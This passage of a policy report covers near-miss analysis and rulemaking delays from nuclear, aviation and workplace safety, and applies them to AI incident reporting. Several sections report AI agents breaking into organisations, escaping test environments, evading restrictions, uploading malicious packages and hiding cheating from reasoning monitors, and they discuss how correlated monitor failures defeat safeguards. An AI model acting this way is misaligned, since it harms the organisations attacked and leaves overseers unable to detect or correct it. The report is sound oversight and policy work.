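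Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators made the same mistake about the water level. They cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the leak continued for over two hours. Much of the core was badly damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if the operators had not cut the flow.

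The manufacturer and the NRC had both investigated the Davis-Besse event, but neither told other plants what their operators should do. At Babcock & Wilcox, the engineer Joe Kelly suggested new guidance in a memo on 1 November 1977. Nine days later, his colleague Frank Walters replied that the operators had acted correctly. Devanney's *A Little Background* attributes part of the resistance to a turf war, since Kelly worked in engineering and another department was responsible for training. Bert Dunn, who headed work on emergency cooling, sent a stronger memo in February 1978. The commission quotes a company memo warning that if the reactor had been at full power, fuel damage would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable". An NRC official and an engineer at another power company had also recognised the danger more than a year before the accident, but their concerns did not reach the plants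 either.

Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, argues in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the manufacturer failed to pass on the warning because it did not understand the event. Its instructors taught that pressure and water level would fall together in a leak, which was wrong for a leak at the top of the pressurizer, and they failed trainees who let the pressurizer fill up. Even Kelly's memo did not mention that the level had risen unexpectedly. Derivan has an interest in blaming the training, since he and his crew made the same mistake, but Walters' reply supports him. So just forwarding the incident report to Three Mile Island might not have been enough. Davis-Besse's own report did not call turning off the pumps an error, because its main writer had been in the control room and thought turning them off was right.

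NRC later scored the Davis-Besse event at one in 1,000, the lowest score that qualifies as significant. Ranking the events of the 1970s by score would therefore have put the one that most resembled Three Mile Island near the bottom of the list. The scores are better as a measure of total danger. NRC lists 28 significant precursors between June 1973 and January 1979, and their probabilities add up to about 0.9 expected core damage accidents. One occurred, in March 1979. However, a single accident would also be compatible with a much lower or higher total, and NRC calculated the probabilities in hindsight. Two events, the Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 failure at Rancho Seco in California, account for 0.7 of the 0.9.

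### Do minor incidents predict major ones?

Davis-Besse can seem to support a popular belief in workplace safety that many small accidents mean a large one is coming. The belief owes much to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official who wrote in 1931 that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers often draw this ratio as a pyramid and conclude that reducing the no-injury accidents at the base will also reduce the major injuries at the top.

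Critics such as the safety consultant Fred Manuele object that nobody can check Heinrich's figures because his original records are not available. A more important objection is that severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones. At BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005, managers had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that the plant was safe. The explosion happened because a tower overflowed with flammable liquid, a risk that rates of slips and cut hands don't measure.

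Comparing airlines offers another test of the pyramid. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Alexander Wang compared airlines' records of non-fatal incidents with their passengers' risk of death. If the pyramid were right, airlines with more incidents should have been deadlier, but higher incident rates did not predict a higher risk of death. The comparison could miss a weak relationship, because fatal crashes are so rare that a single crash can transform an airline's record. Safety-conscious airlines may also record more incidents.

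The lesson of Davis-Besse still holds. The ratio combines accidents with unrelated causes, whereas Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island shared a stuck valve, a misleading water level and a wrong response to it. A near miss is informative about a catastrophe when the two share a causal path. One test is whether fixing the cause of the near miss would also remove a step from the catastrophe. Correct training after Davis-Besse would have passed this test, but a campaign against slippery floors at Texas City would have failed it because slips were not a step in the catastrophe there.

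### An invented calculation for AI

Suppose an AI agent could shut down a region's hospitals only by getting past three safeguards: the isolated computers it runs on, an automated monitor that stops suspicious runs, and the hospitals' own security. Five times a year, an agent gets past the first two. Experts judge that the hospitals' security would fail in 5% of these cases. The expected number of catastrophes is therefore 5 × 0.05, or 0.25 a year, even though none has happened yet.

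The answer is only as good as the 5%.

| Chance that the last safeguard fails | Expected catastrophes a year | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 20 years |
| 5% | 0.25 | 4 years |
| 20% | 1 | 1 year |
| 50% | 2.5 | About 5 months |

A year of near misses is too little data to distinguish these rows reliably. If the hospitals' security stopped all five agents, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true failure rate would still be 45%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 successes in a row, or almost 12 years of near misses at five a year.

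Testing safeguards is faster than waiting for near misses. Nuclear plants regularly test their emergency generators, and a hospital could similarly hire people to stage hundreds of attacks on its safeguards. But an average failure rate from such tests can be badly misleading if the same cause defeats several safeguards.

Suppose that 1% of agents' dangerous attempts use an unusual method that beats each of three safeguards 80% of the time, while the other 99% beat each safeguard only 5% of the time. In a test on a representative mixture of attempts, the last safeguard would fail about 6% of the time. But in practice, the attempts that reach the last safeguard have already beaten the first two, and about 72% of them use the unusual method. The last safeguard therefore fails against about 59% of the attempts that reach it. If five attempts reach it each year, we should expect about three catastrophes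 a year, instead of the 0.3 implied by the test.

At nuclear plants, a single problem has sometimes caused equipment and its backups to fail together. At Salem in New Jersey in 1983, both circuit breakers that should have automatically shut down the reactor stuck because of the same mechanical fault, and an operator had to shut it down by hand. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin in 1975, tiny beads of resin leaked into a water tank and clogged the filters of all three emergency pumps. The second breaker and the extra pumps gave much less protection than they would have if the failures had been independent.

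AI safeguards may also fail from a shared cause. If a developer uses a copy of the agent's model as the monitor, both may make the same mistake about whether an action is allowed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites an experiment in which developers penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating, and the model learned to hide the cheating. Such training would make the agent harder to correct and would also cause a monitor that reads its reasoning to fail.

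### Which AI catastrophes have known sequences?

The NRC can calculate its scores because engineers designed the plants, know most of the ways cooling can fail, and have decades of data on pumps and valves. AI developers have nothing comparable for a whole catastrophe, but some of the sequences of events that could lead to one are much better understood than others.

| Catastrophe | Steps already observed | Step without a known case |
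|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Agents breaking into organisations, taking credentials and spreading malicious software | An agent causing mass casualties or damage of more than $1 billion |
| Biological misuse | Models answering expert questions about viruses in tests | Someone using a model's help to make and release a dangerous virus |
| Loss of control | Agents leaving test environments and evading restrictions | An agent lastingly resisting its developer's attempts to stop it |

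Cyberattacks suit precursor analysis best. Human criminals have already carried out every stage of severe attacks, so analysts know roughly what follows a break-in. Companies can also run test attacks on their own networks to measure how often each defence works. An analyst could take the malicious package that a Claude model uploaded to PyPI and estimate how many more systems would have run it if PyPI's security had missed it, and how many of those belonged to hospitals or power companies. The hardest part to estimate is how far the damage would spread through organisations that depend on one another.

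Analysts know the broad stages of biological misuse: someone must want to do harm, obtain instructions and materials, make the virus and release it. But the model's developer can't see most of these stages. A developer may have a record of a suspicious question without knowing whether a student or a terrorist asked it. A near miss would be informative if someone followed a model's advice and failed at a late stage, but the police or an intelligence agency would be more likely than the developer to know about it. Until there are such cases, the probabilities have to come mainly from laboratory studies.

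Loss of control is the least suitable risk for near-miss analysis. Agents have completed what could be early steps toward it, but researchers disagree about whether the later steps would follow, so analysts have no agreed sequence in which to place an event. Any probability they assigned to a later step, such as a 5% chance that an escaped agent resists shutdown, would be an opinion rather than a measured failure rate. It would be more honest to report which safeguards failed and give no final probability.

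*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* separates the causes of a failure into the system's design, the circumstances in which it ran and the agent's own errors. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into sending someone's private data to a stranger, the developer may have failed to filter the agent's inputs, and the user may have given it more access than the task required. Each cause calls for a different safeguard. To tell which causes mattered, even in part, investigators need logs of the agent's actions and information about the tools it used. Public incident databases usually lack these records.

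Some researchers would rely on expert judgement instead of a calculated probability. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried using statistical models to infer the danger from incident counts and found this inadequate. They propose that expert panels use the data to place each kind of harm in one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". This could work for deepfake fraud, which happens often. But a catastrophe that has never happened would stay in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase however many precursors occurred, although Abraham and colleagues stress that this phase does not mean the harm is impossible.

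### Were the 2026 incidents warnings?

The break-ins of 2026 can look like precursors to an AI catastrophe or like the results of badly configured tests. A sceptic can fairly say that in the most famous cases, developers told agents to hack, sometimes with the usual filters off, and gave them internet access they should not have had. Customers do not use the models under these conditions, and blocking that access would have prevented the harm. On this view, the incidents help predict more accidents in careless tests, but very little else.

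The opposing view is that a configuration error is the kind of first failure precursor analysis is meant to catch. The NRC counts broken equipment regardless of fault, and it would not dismiss a stuck valve because a working one would have prevented the leak. The Davis-Besse incident also happened under unusually mild conditions, at 9% power, and Walters' conclusion that the operators had done the right thing proved disastrous.

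Each view fits some of the incidents better than others. In the calculation above, the risk is the number of times a year that agents defeat the early safeguards, multiplied by the chance that the last one fails. Better test environments reduce the first number, but they don't make an agent less willing to break into a system it was never asked to attack, and that willingness could matter wherever the agent runs. The Australian Medicare case is therefore a more worrying precursor than the Hugging Face breach, even though it drew less attention. It was still a test, but the agent's task was to research medical spending, not to hack. The agent that attacked a Matplotlib volunteer in a blog post was not being tested, but the harm it did was far from catastrophic.

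Later incidents could help settle the dispute. If the sceptics are right, only a small share of tests should lead to break-ins once developers have secured their test environments, and agents doing ordinary work should seldom attempt them. There is little evidence so far. In late October, three months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their first break-ins, agents run by the testing company Trajectory Labs targeted Epoch AI's website. The problem had evidently continued despite the publicity, but a sceptic could attribute this case, too, to a failure of testing.

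## How long does it take to get from incidents to binding rules?

On 17 July 1996, vapour in a nearly empty fuel tank exploded aboard TWA Flight 800, killing all 230 people on the plane. Twelve years later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, issued a rule to make such vapour less likely to explode. Airlines had nine more years to modify 2,730 existing aircraft, according to Claims Journal's *New Air Safety Rule Aims to Prevent Airplane Fuel Tank Explosions* (2008).

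How long a rule takes depends on where the clock starts and stops. The text of the rule, FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008), gives dates for five stages:

- First incident: between 1960 and 2008, fuel tank explosions damaged or destroyed 18 aircraft.
- Recognised pattern: the FAA began ordering changes to fuel tanks after the 1996 explosion.
- Proposal: 23 November 2005.
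- Final rule: 21 July 2008.
- Compliance: airlines could not carry passengers in unmodified aircraft after 2016, though some could get an extra year.

From proposal to final rule, the process took two years and eight months. From TWA 800 to compliance, it took more than 20 years.

Some of the delay improved the rule. In *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review, Flammability Reduction* (2001), the FAA first required manufacturers to show that nothing in a tank could ignite the vapour. Reports from aircraft in service then revealed dangers that the manufacturers' reviews had missed. On one Airbus model, a badly fitted screw could fall into a pump's wiring and cause a spark. A Boeing 777 had flown for over 30 days with an open hole between its fuel tank and its wheel well, where hot brakes could have ignited the vapour. The FAA concluded that it would never find every source of ignition,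 so it had to deal with the vapour too. Near misses helped to shape a binding rule, although the work began only after a disaster. Research during those years also made the necessary equipment far cheaper than engineers had expected.

The evidence was still limited enough to dispute. Aircraft with the riskiest tank design had suffered only three explosions in about 430 million flight hours. The FAA assumed that the 2001 measures would prevent 50% of future explosions. An airline association argued that they would prevent 90%, which would have left too little benefit to justify the new rule's cost.

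### Seven years and nine months for a workplace standard

In 2012 GAO examined the 58 significant safety and health standards that OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, had issued from 1981 to 2010. OSHA took an average of 93 months, or seven years and nine months, to develop and issue each one. It took roughly 54 months to publish a proposal and another 39 to issue the final rule.

The fastest standard took 15 months. It set exposure limits for hundreds of air contaminants at once, and a federal court struck it down because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk at existing levels. The slowest, which covered scaffolds on construction sites, took 19 years. Revae Moran, who led the study, says in Safety+Health's *A delayed process* that nobody had documented why.

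Experts and officials told GAO that the delays had three main causes. Congress and successive presidents had added procedures since 1980, including a consultation with small businesses that takes about eight months. OSHA's priorities often changed with its leaders, who typically stayed for about three years. Courts also demanded more evidence from OSHA than from most agencies, and OSHA had to show that a standard was feasible in every affected industry. Its staff had to visit workplaces to do this, and owners could refuse them entry. These explanations come from interviews, so they don't show how many months each cause added.

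The average understates how long workers waited for protection. GAO measured from when OSHA announced that it was working on a standard, which could be long after the first injury, and stopped before employers had to comply. It also counted only finished standards, which left out the silica standard that OSHA had been working on since 1997 and still had not issued when GAO published its study.

An AI regulator might work faster than OSHA because it would oversee a few dozen developers instead of millions of workplaces. But it would have less settled science to draw on than OSHA had for scaffolds.

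### From disaster to rule

The next table starts the clock at a well-known disaster and stops it when a government adopted a law or final rule.

| Disaster | Law or rule | Time between | Earlier or later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide linked to birth defects, autumn 1961 | US drug law, October 1962 | 1 year | The Senate had begun work on drug law in 1959 |
| Chemical release at Seveso, Italy, July 1976 | European directive on major industrial accidents, June 1982 | 6 years | Countries had until January 1984 to apply it |
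| Rail collision at Chatsworth, California, September 2008 | US law requiring automatic train control, October 2008 | 1 month | Investigators had recommended the technology since about 1970; the first deadline was the end of 2015 |
| Colgan Air crash near Buffalo, February 2009 | Pilot qualification rule, July 2013 | 4 years, 5 months | Congress ordered the rule in 2010 |
| TWA 800, July 1996 | Fuel-tank rule, July 2008 | 12 years | Airlines had until the end of 2016 |

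In the two fastest cases, much of the work came before the disaster. The sedative thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The FDA credits the tragedy with drawing public attention to legislation that was already pending. After the Chatsworth collision, Congress required a technology that accident investigators had wanted for almost four decades. Railways missed the 2015 deadline and Congress extended it, so passengers waited far longer than a month for the protection.

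A disaster can also help pass a rule that does not address its cause. The 1962 law is best known for requiring companies to prove that a drug works, but the problem with thalidomide was safety. The law also tightened control of experimental drugs, which was relevant because about 20,000 Americans had received thalidomide without the FDA ever approving it. The rule that followed the Colgan crash generally requires airline co-pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience, but both Colgan pilots had more than that.

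These five cases are famous disasters that ended in rules, not a random sample, and the table leaves out evidence that never led to a rule. For example, no general rule has followed the crash reports for automated vehicles, so they would have no end date in the table. The table shows that a government can act within a month or take 12 years, but the average of these cases would not predict how long an AI rule will take.

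### The 737 MAX and emergency action

A regulator may be able to restrict a single product in days, even if it needs years to write a general rule. The FAA used this power on the Boeing 737 MAX twice after the aircraft's first fatal crash.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia had trouble controlling their MAX but landed safely. According to a hearing memo from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019), the crew reported the problems, and the airline serviced and tested the aircraft and judged it ready to fly. It crashed the next day, killing 189 people.

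Nine days later, on 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond if the problem recurred. The directive was legally binding, but it applied to one type of aircraft and left the software unchanged.

On 3 December the FAA estimated that the MAX might have as many as 15 more fatal accidents over its service life if Boeing did not change the software, according to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which a Boeing official had told pilots might take about six weeks. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, 135 days after the first crash.

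The estimate did not clearly show that another crash was imminent. If the accidents were spread evenly over a 30-year service life, there would be one every two years, and the chance of one in the 97 days between the estimate and the Ethiopian crash would be about 12%. The FAA's figures would have implied a lower chance, since airlines were flying far fewer of the planes in 2018 than they expected to fly later.

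The estimate also assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* calls this assumption a gross overestimate. According to the report, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator in 2012, a delay that could have destroyed a real aircraft. Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA about this. A regulator with emergency powers and a risk calculation may therefore still act too late because the company has not shared an important fact.

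Stephen Dickson, who later headed the FAA, told Congress that the agency had believed the directive was enough, according to Aerospace America. A government watchdog found that the FAA's response was consistent with its own risk-assessment process, according to HSToday. That suggests the process needed to change. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* adds that the guidance for such assessments was a decade old and that the agency lacked data on how pilots behave.

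The FAA acted much faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX near Portland, Oregon. The FAA says it grounded the affected aircraft within hours, although nobody had died. It had the power to ground aircraft in the earlier case too, but waited until after a second accident.

General reform took longer than either grounding. In December 2020, more than two years after the Lion Air crash, Congress changed the law on how the FAA certifies new aircraft.

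For AI, the European Commission has a power somewhat like grounding aircraft. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the company if it refuses. But taking a model off the market might not stop its developer from using it internally, and some of the 2026 break-ins involved models that the public could not use. California's SB 53 gives no comparable power to the office that receives incident reports.

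### How far AI could advance in the meantime

One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that this length doubles roughly every four months. The UK's AI Security Institute gives a similar figure, 4.2 months, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The research organisation METR, which developed the measure, found a longer doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 as a whole.

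The table converts some of the intervals above into doublings at both rates.

| Interval | Length | Doublings at four months each | Doublings at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MAX crash to emergency directive | 9 days | Less than 0.1 | Less than 0.1 |
| First MAX crash to grounding | 135 days | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| One year | 12 months | 3 | 1.7 |
| Colgan crash to pilot rule | 53 months | 13.3 | 7.6 |
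| Seven years | 84 months | 21 | 12 |
| Average OSHA standard | 93 months | 23.3 | 13.3 |

Three doublings would turn a one-hour task into an eight-hour one, and twenty-one would turn it into a task of about 2.1 million hours, or more than a thousand years of full-time work. The second figure is too far beyond what researchers have measured to be a forecast, and METR considers even its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. But even if the trend lasted only a year or two instead of seven, at either rate a regulator would be writing rules for models considerably more capable than those in the incident reports.

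The length of the tasks a model can complete does not measure how dangerous it is. A model that can spend a week tidying a company's accounts may be harmless, but one that can break into a hospital's network in ten minutes is dangerous. The false murder tip in Philadelphia came from one of Anthropic's less capable models. Better safeguards could also make a more capable model safer than its predecessor. And if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations adopt AI slowly, harm may grow much more slowly than task length.

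A rule that takes years to make is most likely to be out of date if it depends on details of the technology. A rule listing the ways AI agents escaped from tests in 2026 might miss the methods of 2030, but a duty to keep test systems from reaching outside computers would still make sense. The FAA took the second approach with fuel tanks, limiting how much of the time the vapour could be flammable and letting manufacturers choose how to comply.

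### What makes rules faster

Existing legal authority saves the most time, because an agency that has it doesn't have to wait for a legislature. This is why the FAA could issue its MAX directive in nine days and TSA could impose security measures on pipelines within 11 weeks of the Colonial attack. California, by contrast, needs a new law to change what SB 53 requires.

Deadlines seem to speed up rulemaking. Congress or the courts set deadlines for nine of the 58 standards in GAO's study, and those nine took 55 months on average. GAO's figures imply an average of about 100 months for the other 49. The deadlines may not explain the whole difference, since Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures. Agencies can also miss deadlines, as CISA did with its rule on reporting cyber incidents.

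Assigning more staff to one rule can speed it up but set back others. OSHA usually assigned about five people to a standard. For its ergonomics standard, meant to prevent muscle and joint injuries, it used nearly 50 full-time staff and half of its economists, and finished within a year of publishing the proposal. Work on several other standards suffered, and Congress then cancelled the ergonomics standard.

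Emergency powers are useful only if courts uphold their use. OSHA can issue a temporary standard without the usual consultation if workers face "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them. It issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or overturned at least part of five. In the last case, OSHA estimated that six months of stricter asbestos limits would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. The court found this projection too uncertain and noted that OSHA expected to issue a permanent standard within a year. OSHA had issued no more temporary standards by the time of GAO's study.

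The asbestos ruling matters for AI because decades of medical evidence had shown that asbestos kills. An agency that had to show "grave danger" from an AI catastrophe that has never happened would have a much weaker case. But the outcome depends partly on the agency. The American mine safety regulator has a similar emergency power and used it five times between 1987 and GAO's study without a legal challenge. It oversees one industry, inspects every mine at least twice a year and has a research group devoted to mining.

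Companies can also weaken the case for an emergency rule by fixing the problem themselves. In 2006 OSHA received a request for a temporary standard on diacetyl, a butter flavouring that had caused severe lung disease among popcorn factory workers. Officials thought they could prove grave danger, but manufacturers had already improved ventilation and started replacing the ingredient, which made it harder to argue that a standard was necessary. AI developers could have the same effect by tightening their test environments after a break-in.

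Drafting standards in advance can save years. When Congress created OSHA, it let the agency adopt existing industry and federal standards during its first two years without the usual procedures. OSHA adopted hundreds of requirements this way, but the law did not require it to update them, and most had not changed by 2012, four decades later. An AI regulator could adopt the industry's current testing practices, but it would need to revise them often. The Clean Air Act requires the US environmental regulator to review certain pollution standards at least every eight years, which is long enough for 24 doublings at the four-month rate.

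## How could AI incident reporting give better and earlier evidence?

In November 2026 California's government published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of proposals for strengthening the state's AI laws. One would cut developers' deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This would reduce only the reporting lag, which was the smaller part of the delay in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases.

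Other weaknesses in the evidence need other remedies, each with its own cost.

| Weakness | Remedy | Main cost | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports arrive only after harm | Require reports of near misses | More reports to read | Nuclear regulators have scored near misses since 1979 |
| Models used only inside a company escape the duty | Cover training, testing and internal use | Reveals unreleased products | Agents broke into real organisations during tests |
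| Counts lack exposure | Require the number of agent runs | Reveals commercial information | Waymo needed mileage to compare its cars with human drivers |
| Companies wait until they know the facts | Short first notice, full report later | Two filings, and some early errors | OpenAI spent 30 days checking facts before telling Australia |
| Nobody notices the incident | Search the logs | Staff time and loss of privacy | Anthropic found three break-ins within two days of starting to look |
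| The cause is unknown | Independent investigation | Scarce experts and access to secrets | Aviation and nuclear investigators have found causes that companies missed |
| Other developers don't hear | Share findings between authorities and companies | Leaks | Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI went public |

### Reports before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much the government could learn from an incident. Developers might have to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced skill in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but developers would no longer have to establish either one before a report was required.

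The Hugging Face breach would easily have met this test. But "unexpected" is also a matter of judgement, and a company that had often seen its agents cheat could say it expected the next case. A criterion based on a plain fact, such as whether an agent reached a computer outside the test environment, would be harder to dispute, just as carmakers can't easily dispute whether an airbag deployed.

GovAI would extend the reporting duty to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with nuclear power and aviation as a sector that poses extreme risks to national security. But its reporting duty would cover systems only after deployment, so it could miss a break-in by an unreleased model.

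A wider duty could bring the authority more reports than it can review. Automated monitors already raise many alerts that people have to check, and Sidhu and colleagues expect that catching incidents while limiting alerts will get harder as systems grow. Arnold and Llerena propose matching the reporting effort to the severity of the event. In an emergency, a developer would send a simple notice first and a thorough report afterwards. It would cover less urgent events in periodic reports. The FDA did something similar with medical devices, but its periodic summaries kept millions of reports out of public view. To avoid this, periodic AI reports would have to state how many events they cover, and the authority would have to publish the totals.

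A wider reporting duty would also give companies more reason not to test for dangerous behaviour. To counter this, Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for risk assessments and let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Anonymity protects a company that found a problem, but the authority then can't ask that company questions.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, suggests protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, while punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting. GovAI suggests testing such a "safe harbour" in a pilot first. American aviation has had a version of this protection for half a century.

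### The near miss before TWA 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was heading for Dulles airport near Washington in bad weather when a controller cleared it for its approach. The crew thought this meant they could descend to 1,800 feet, while the controller thought they were still responsible for avoiding high ground. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

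The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports in 1976. Analysts with aviation experience read each report and may call the sender for details. They remove anything that could identify the sender before adding the report to a public database. If a report describes an urgent danger, such as a misleading chart, NASA alerts the people who can fix it.

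A pilot who breaks a rule can avoid a fine or suspension by proving that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days, although the FAA may still record the violation. This waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incompetence, nor does it cover pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

These rules encourage reporting but make the reports unsuitable for measuring rates. A pilot who thinks a controller saw the mistake has more to gain from the waiver than one who thinks nobody noticed. Most reports are voluntary, and the database does not record how many flights had no problems. Five hundred reports about a confusing runway sign would justify replacing the sign, but they would not show how often it confuses crews or whether the problem is growing.

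An AI version could collect reports from engineers, contractors and outside testers about events that a company considered too minor to report. It would need a host that cannot punish anyone and analysts who understand the systems. AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit from their employer, so it would also need to protect them against those. California's November proposals would help by extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

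Removing names from incident reports would protect AI engineers less than it protects pilots. Thousands of crews fly similar routes, so an anonymous report is harder to trace to one of them, but a description of an unusual AI test could identify the company and perhaps the team.

Independent researchers may need protection too, since they found the wiki and RubyGems incidents. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* notes that the state's 2025 report criticised companies for implicitly threatening to ban such researchers and called for a safe harbour for them.

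### How Sentinel looks for harm

A confidential reporting system still depends on somebody noticing a problem. In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew Vioxx, Congress told the FDA to build a system that would search health data for signs of harm from drugs. That system, Sentinel, became fully operational in 2016.

Insurers and health systems keep the records on their own computers but convert them to a common format. When the FDA wants to know whether a drug causes bleeding, for example, a coordinating centre writes a search program and sends it to each one. They run it and return mostly totals, such as how many people took the drug, for how long, and how many bled. The FDA can combine the results without holding a national database of patients' records.

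Because the totals include exposure, they can correct a misleading count. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. In 2012 it used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, an older drug, and found no higher rate of bleeding with dabigatran. Doctors may have been more likely to report bleeding from a new drug. But the pilot study made little adjustment for differences between the patients. In 2014 a larger, more careful FDA study of Medicare patients found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the stomach and intestines, a danger the pilot had missed.

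In an AI equivalent, an authority would send the same question to every developer. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that questions follow a fixed form, stating who or what is at risk, how it is exposed, which event counts and over what period. For example, the authority might ask how many of the agent runs with internet access between January and March entered a computer system that was not on the task's list of permitted targets. Each developer would search its logs and return the number of runs and the number of matches for each model.

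This would work only if developers kept suitable logs. Sidhu and colleagues warn that investigators may not be able to trace what happened from the memory systems agents use. GovAI wants governments to specify which data developers must preserve and to require more reliable ways of identifying whose agent did something. Better identification would have helped Hugging Face in July.

Checking the answers would be harder than in medicine, because a developer would be searching for its own failures. An insurer doesn't make the drugs it pays for, so it has little reason to hide their side effects. An auditor could stage some break-ins without telling the monitoring team and see how many the developer's search found. It could also compare the answers with records from cloud providers and from organisations that AI agents had attacked.

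Privacy would restrict the searches even if the company shared only totals. Sidhu and colleagues caution that combining data or replacing names with codes may not fully protect users, because attackers can sometimes still identify them. Health agencies often withhold very small totals for this reason, but doing so here would hide the rare events that matter most. The authority could instead receive the small totals in confidence and publish broader ones.

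Trade secrets and security create similar problems. Competitors could infer a developer's progress from the number of runs of an unreleased model, and a detailed account of a break-in could help someone repeat it. SB 53, in the text reproduced by CounselStack, restricts reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know. This protects secrets but may keep warnings from people elsewhere who could act on them.

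### Who investigates, and who hears

Arnold and Llerena object to state laws that limit the sharing of internal-use assessments. They would send the information to governors, legislatures and, where national security is at risk, the federal government. They would also share some of it with allied governments and with companies that have the same security flaw. If those companies weren't told, a developer might not learn of a rival's near miss, just as TWA's pilots didn't learn of United's.

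GovAI's proposal would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would then have to plan how to fix the failures, and someone would check that they had fixed them. This goes further than a better reporting form because it would cover what the company does after the incident.

Investigators must also be independent of the companies that pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers. The November proposals would let the state revoke an auditor's licence for lack of independence. They also suggest that officials consider assigning auditors instead of letting developers choose them. This would remove one conflict of interest, but it wouldn't increase the number of people with the necessary expertise.

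### How the proposals differ

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. CSET explains that citizen reports come from the public, journalists and watchdogs. In later work on mandatory reporting, Dixon and Frase count near misses as incidents and list what every report should contain, including technical data, the severity of the harm and the people affected. An earlier framework by Mia Hoffmann and Frase separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. If an authority recorded the two separately, extending the law to near misses would not make harm appear to rise suddenly.

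| Proposal | What companies would report | What else it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Llerena | Informative events, including those involving nonpublic models | Gives agencies power to investigate and refine the rules |
| Dixon and Frase | Incidents and near misses | Adds voluntary and citizen reports and standard contents |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Leaves open whether near misses should count | Offers monitoring guidelines and a common template |
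| California, November 2026 | More kinds of safety incident, within 48 hours | Adds safety standards, auditors and a power to shut down models |

Sidhu and colleagues prioritize consistency, which would make reports easier to combine but would not require anyone to submit them. Arnold and Llerena put more trust in an agency that can adjust the categories as it learns. That suits a fast-changing technology, but each change would make counts harder to compare from year to year.

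California's proposals go furthest. Newsom's September order asked for ways to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026). The resulting report also recommends binding standards and independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), in which the governor is promoting his own policy. None of these proposals can take effect without the legislature. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

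Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) take a less sweeping view in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. They see the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and say California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Several of the writers have since joined organisations with a stake in the result, including Anthropic and the state office that receives the reports.

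### Writing a trigger in advance

Earlier evidence saves little time if lawmakers start debating only after it arrives. A legislature could settle part of the response beforehand by writing a trigger into law. It would have to specify:

- the event or rate that counts
- who verifies it
- which duty then starts
- how soon the developer must comply
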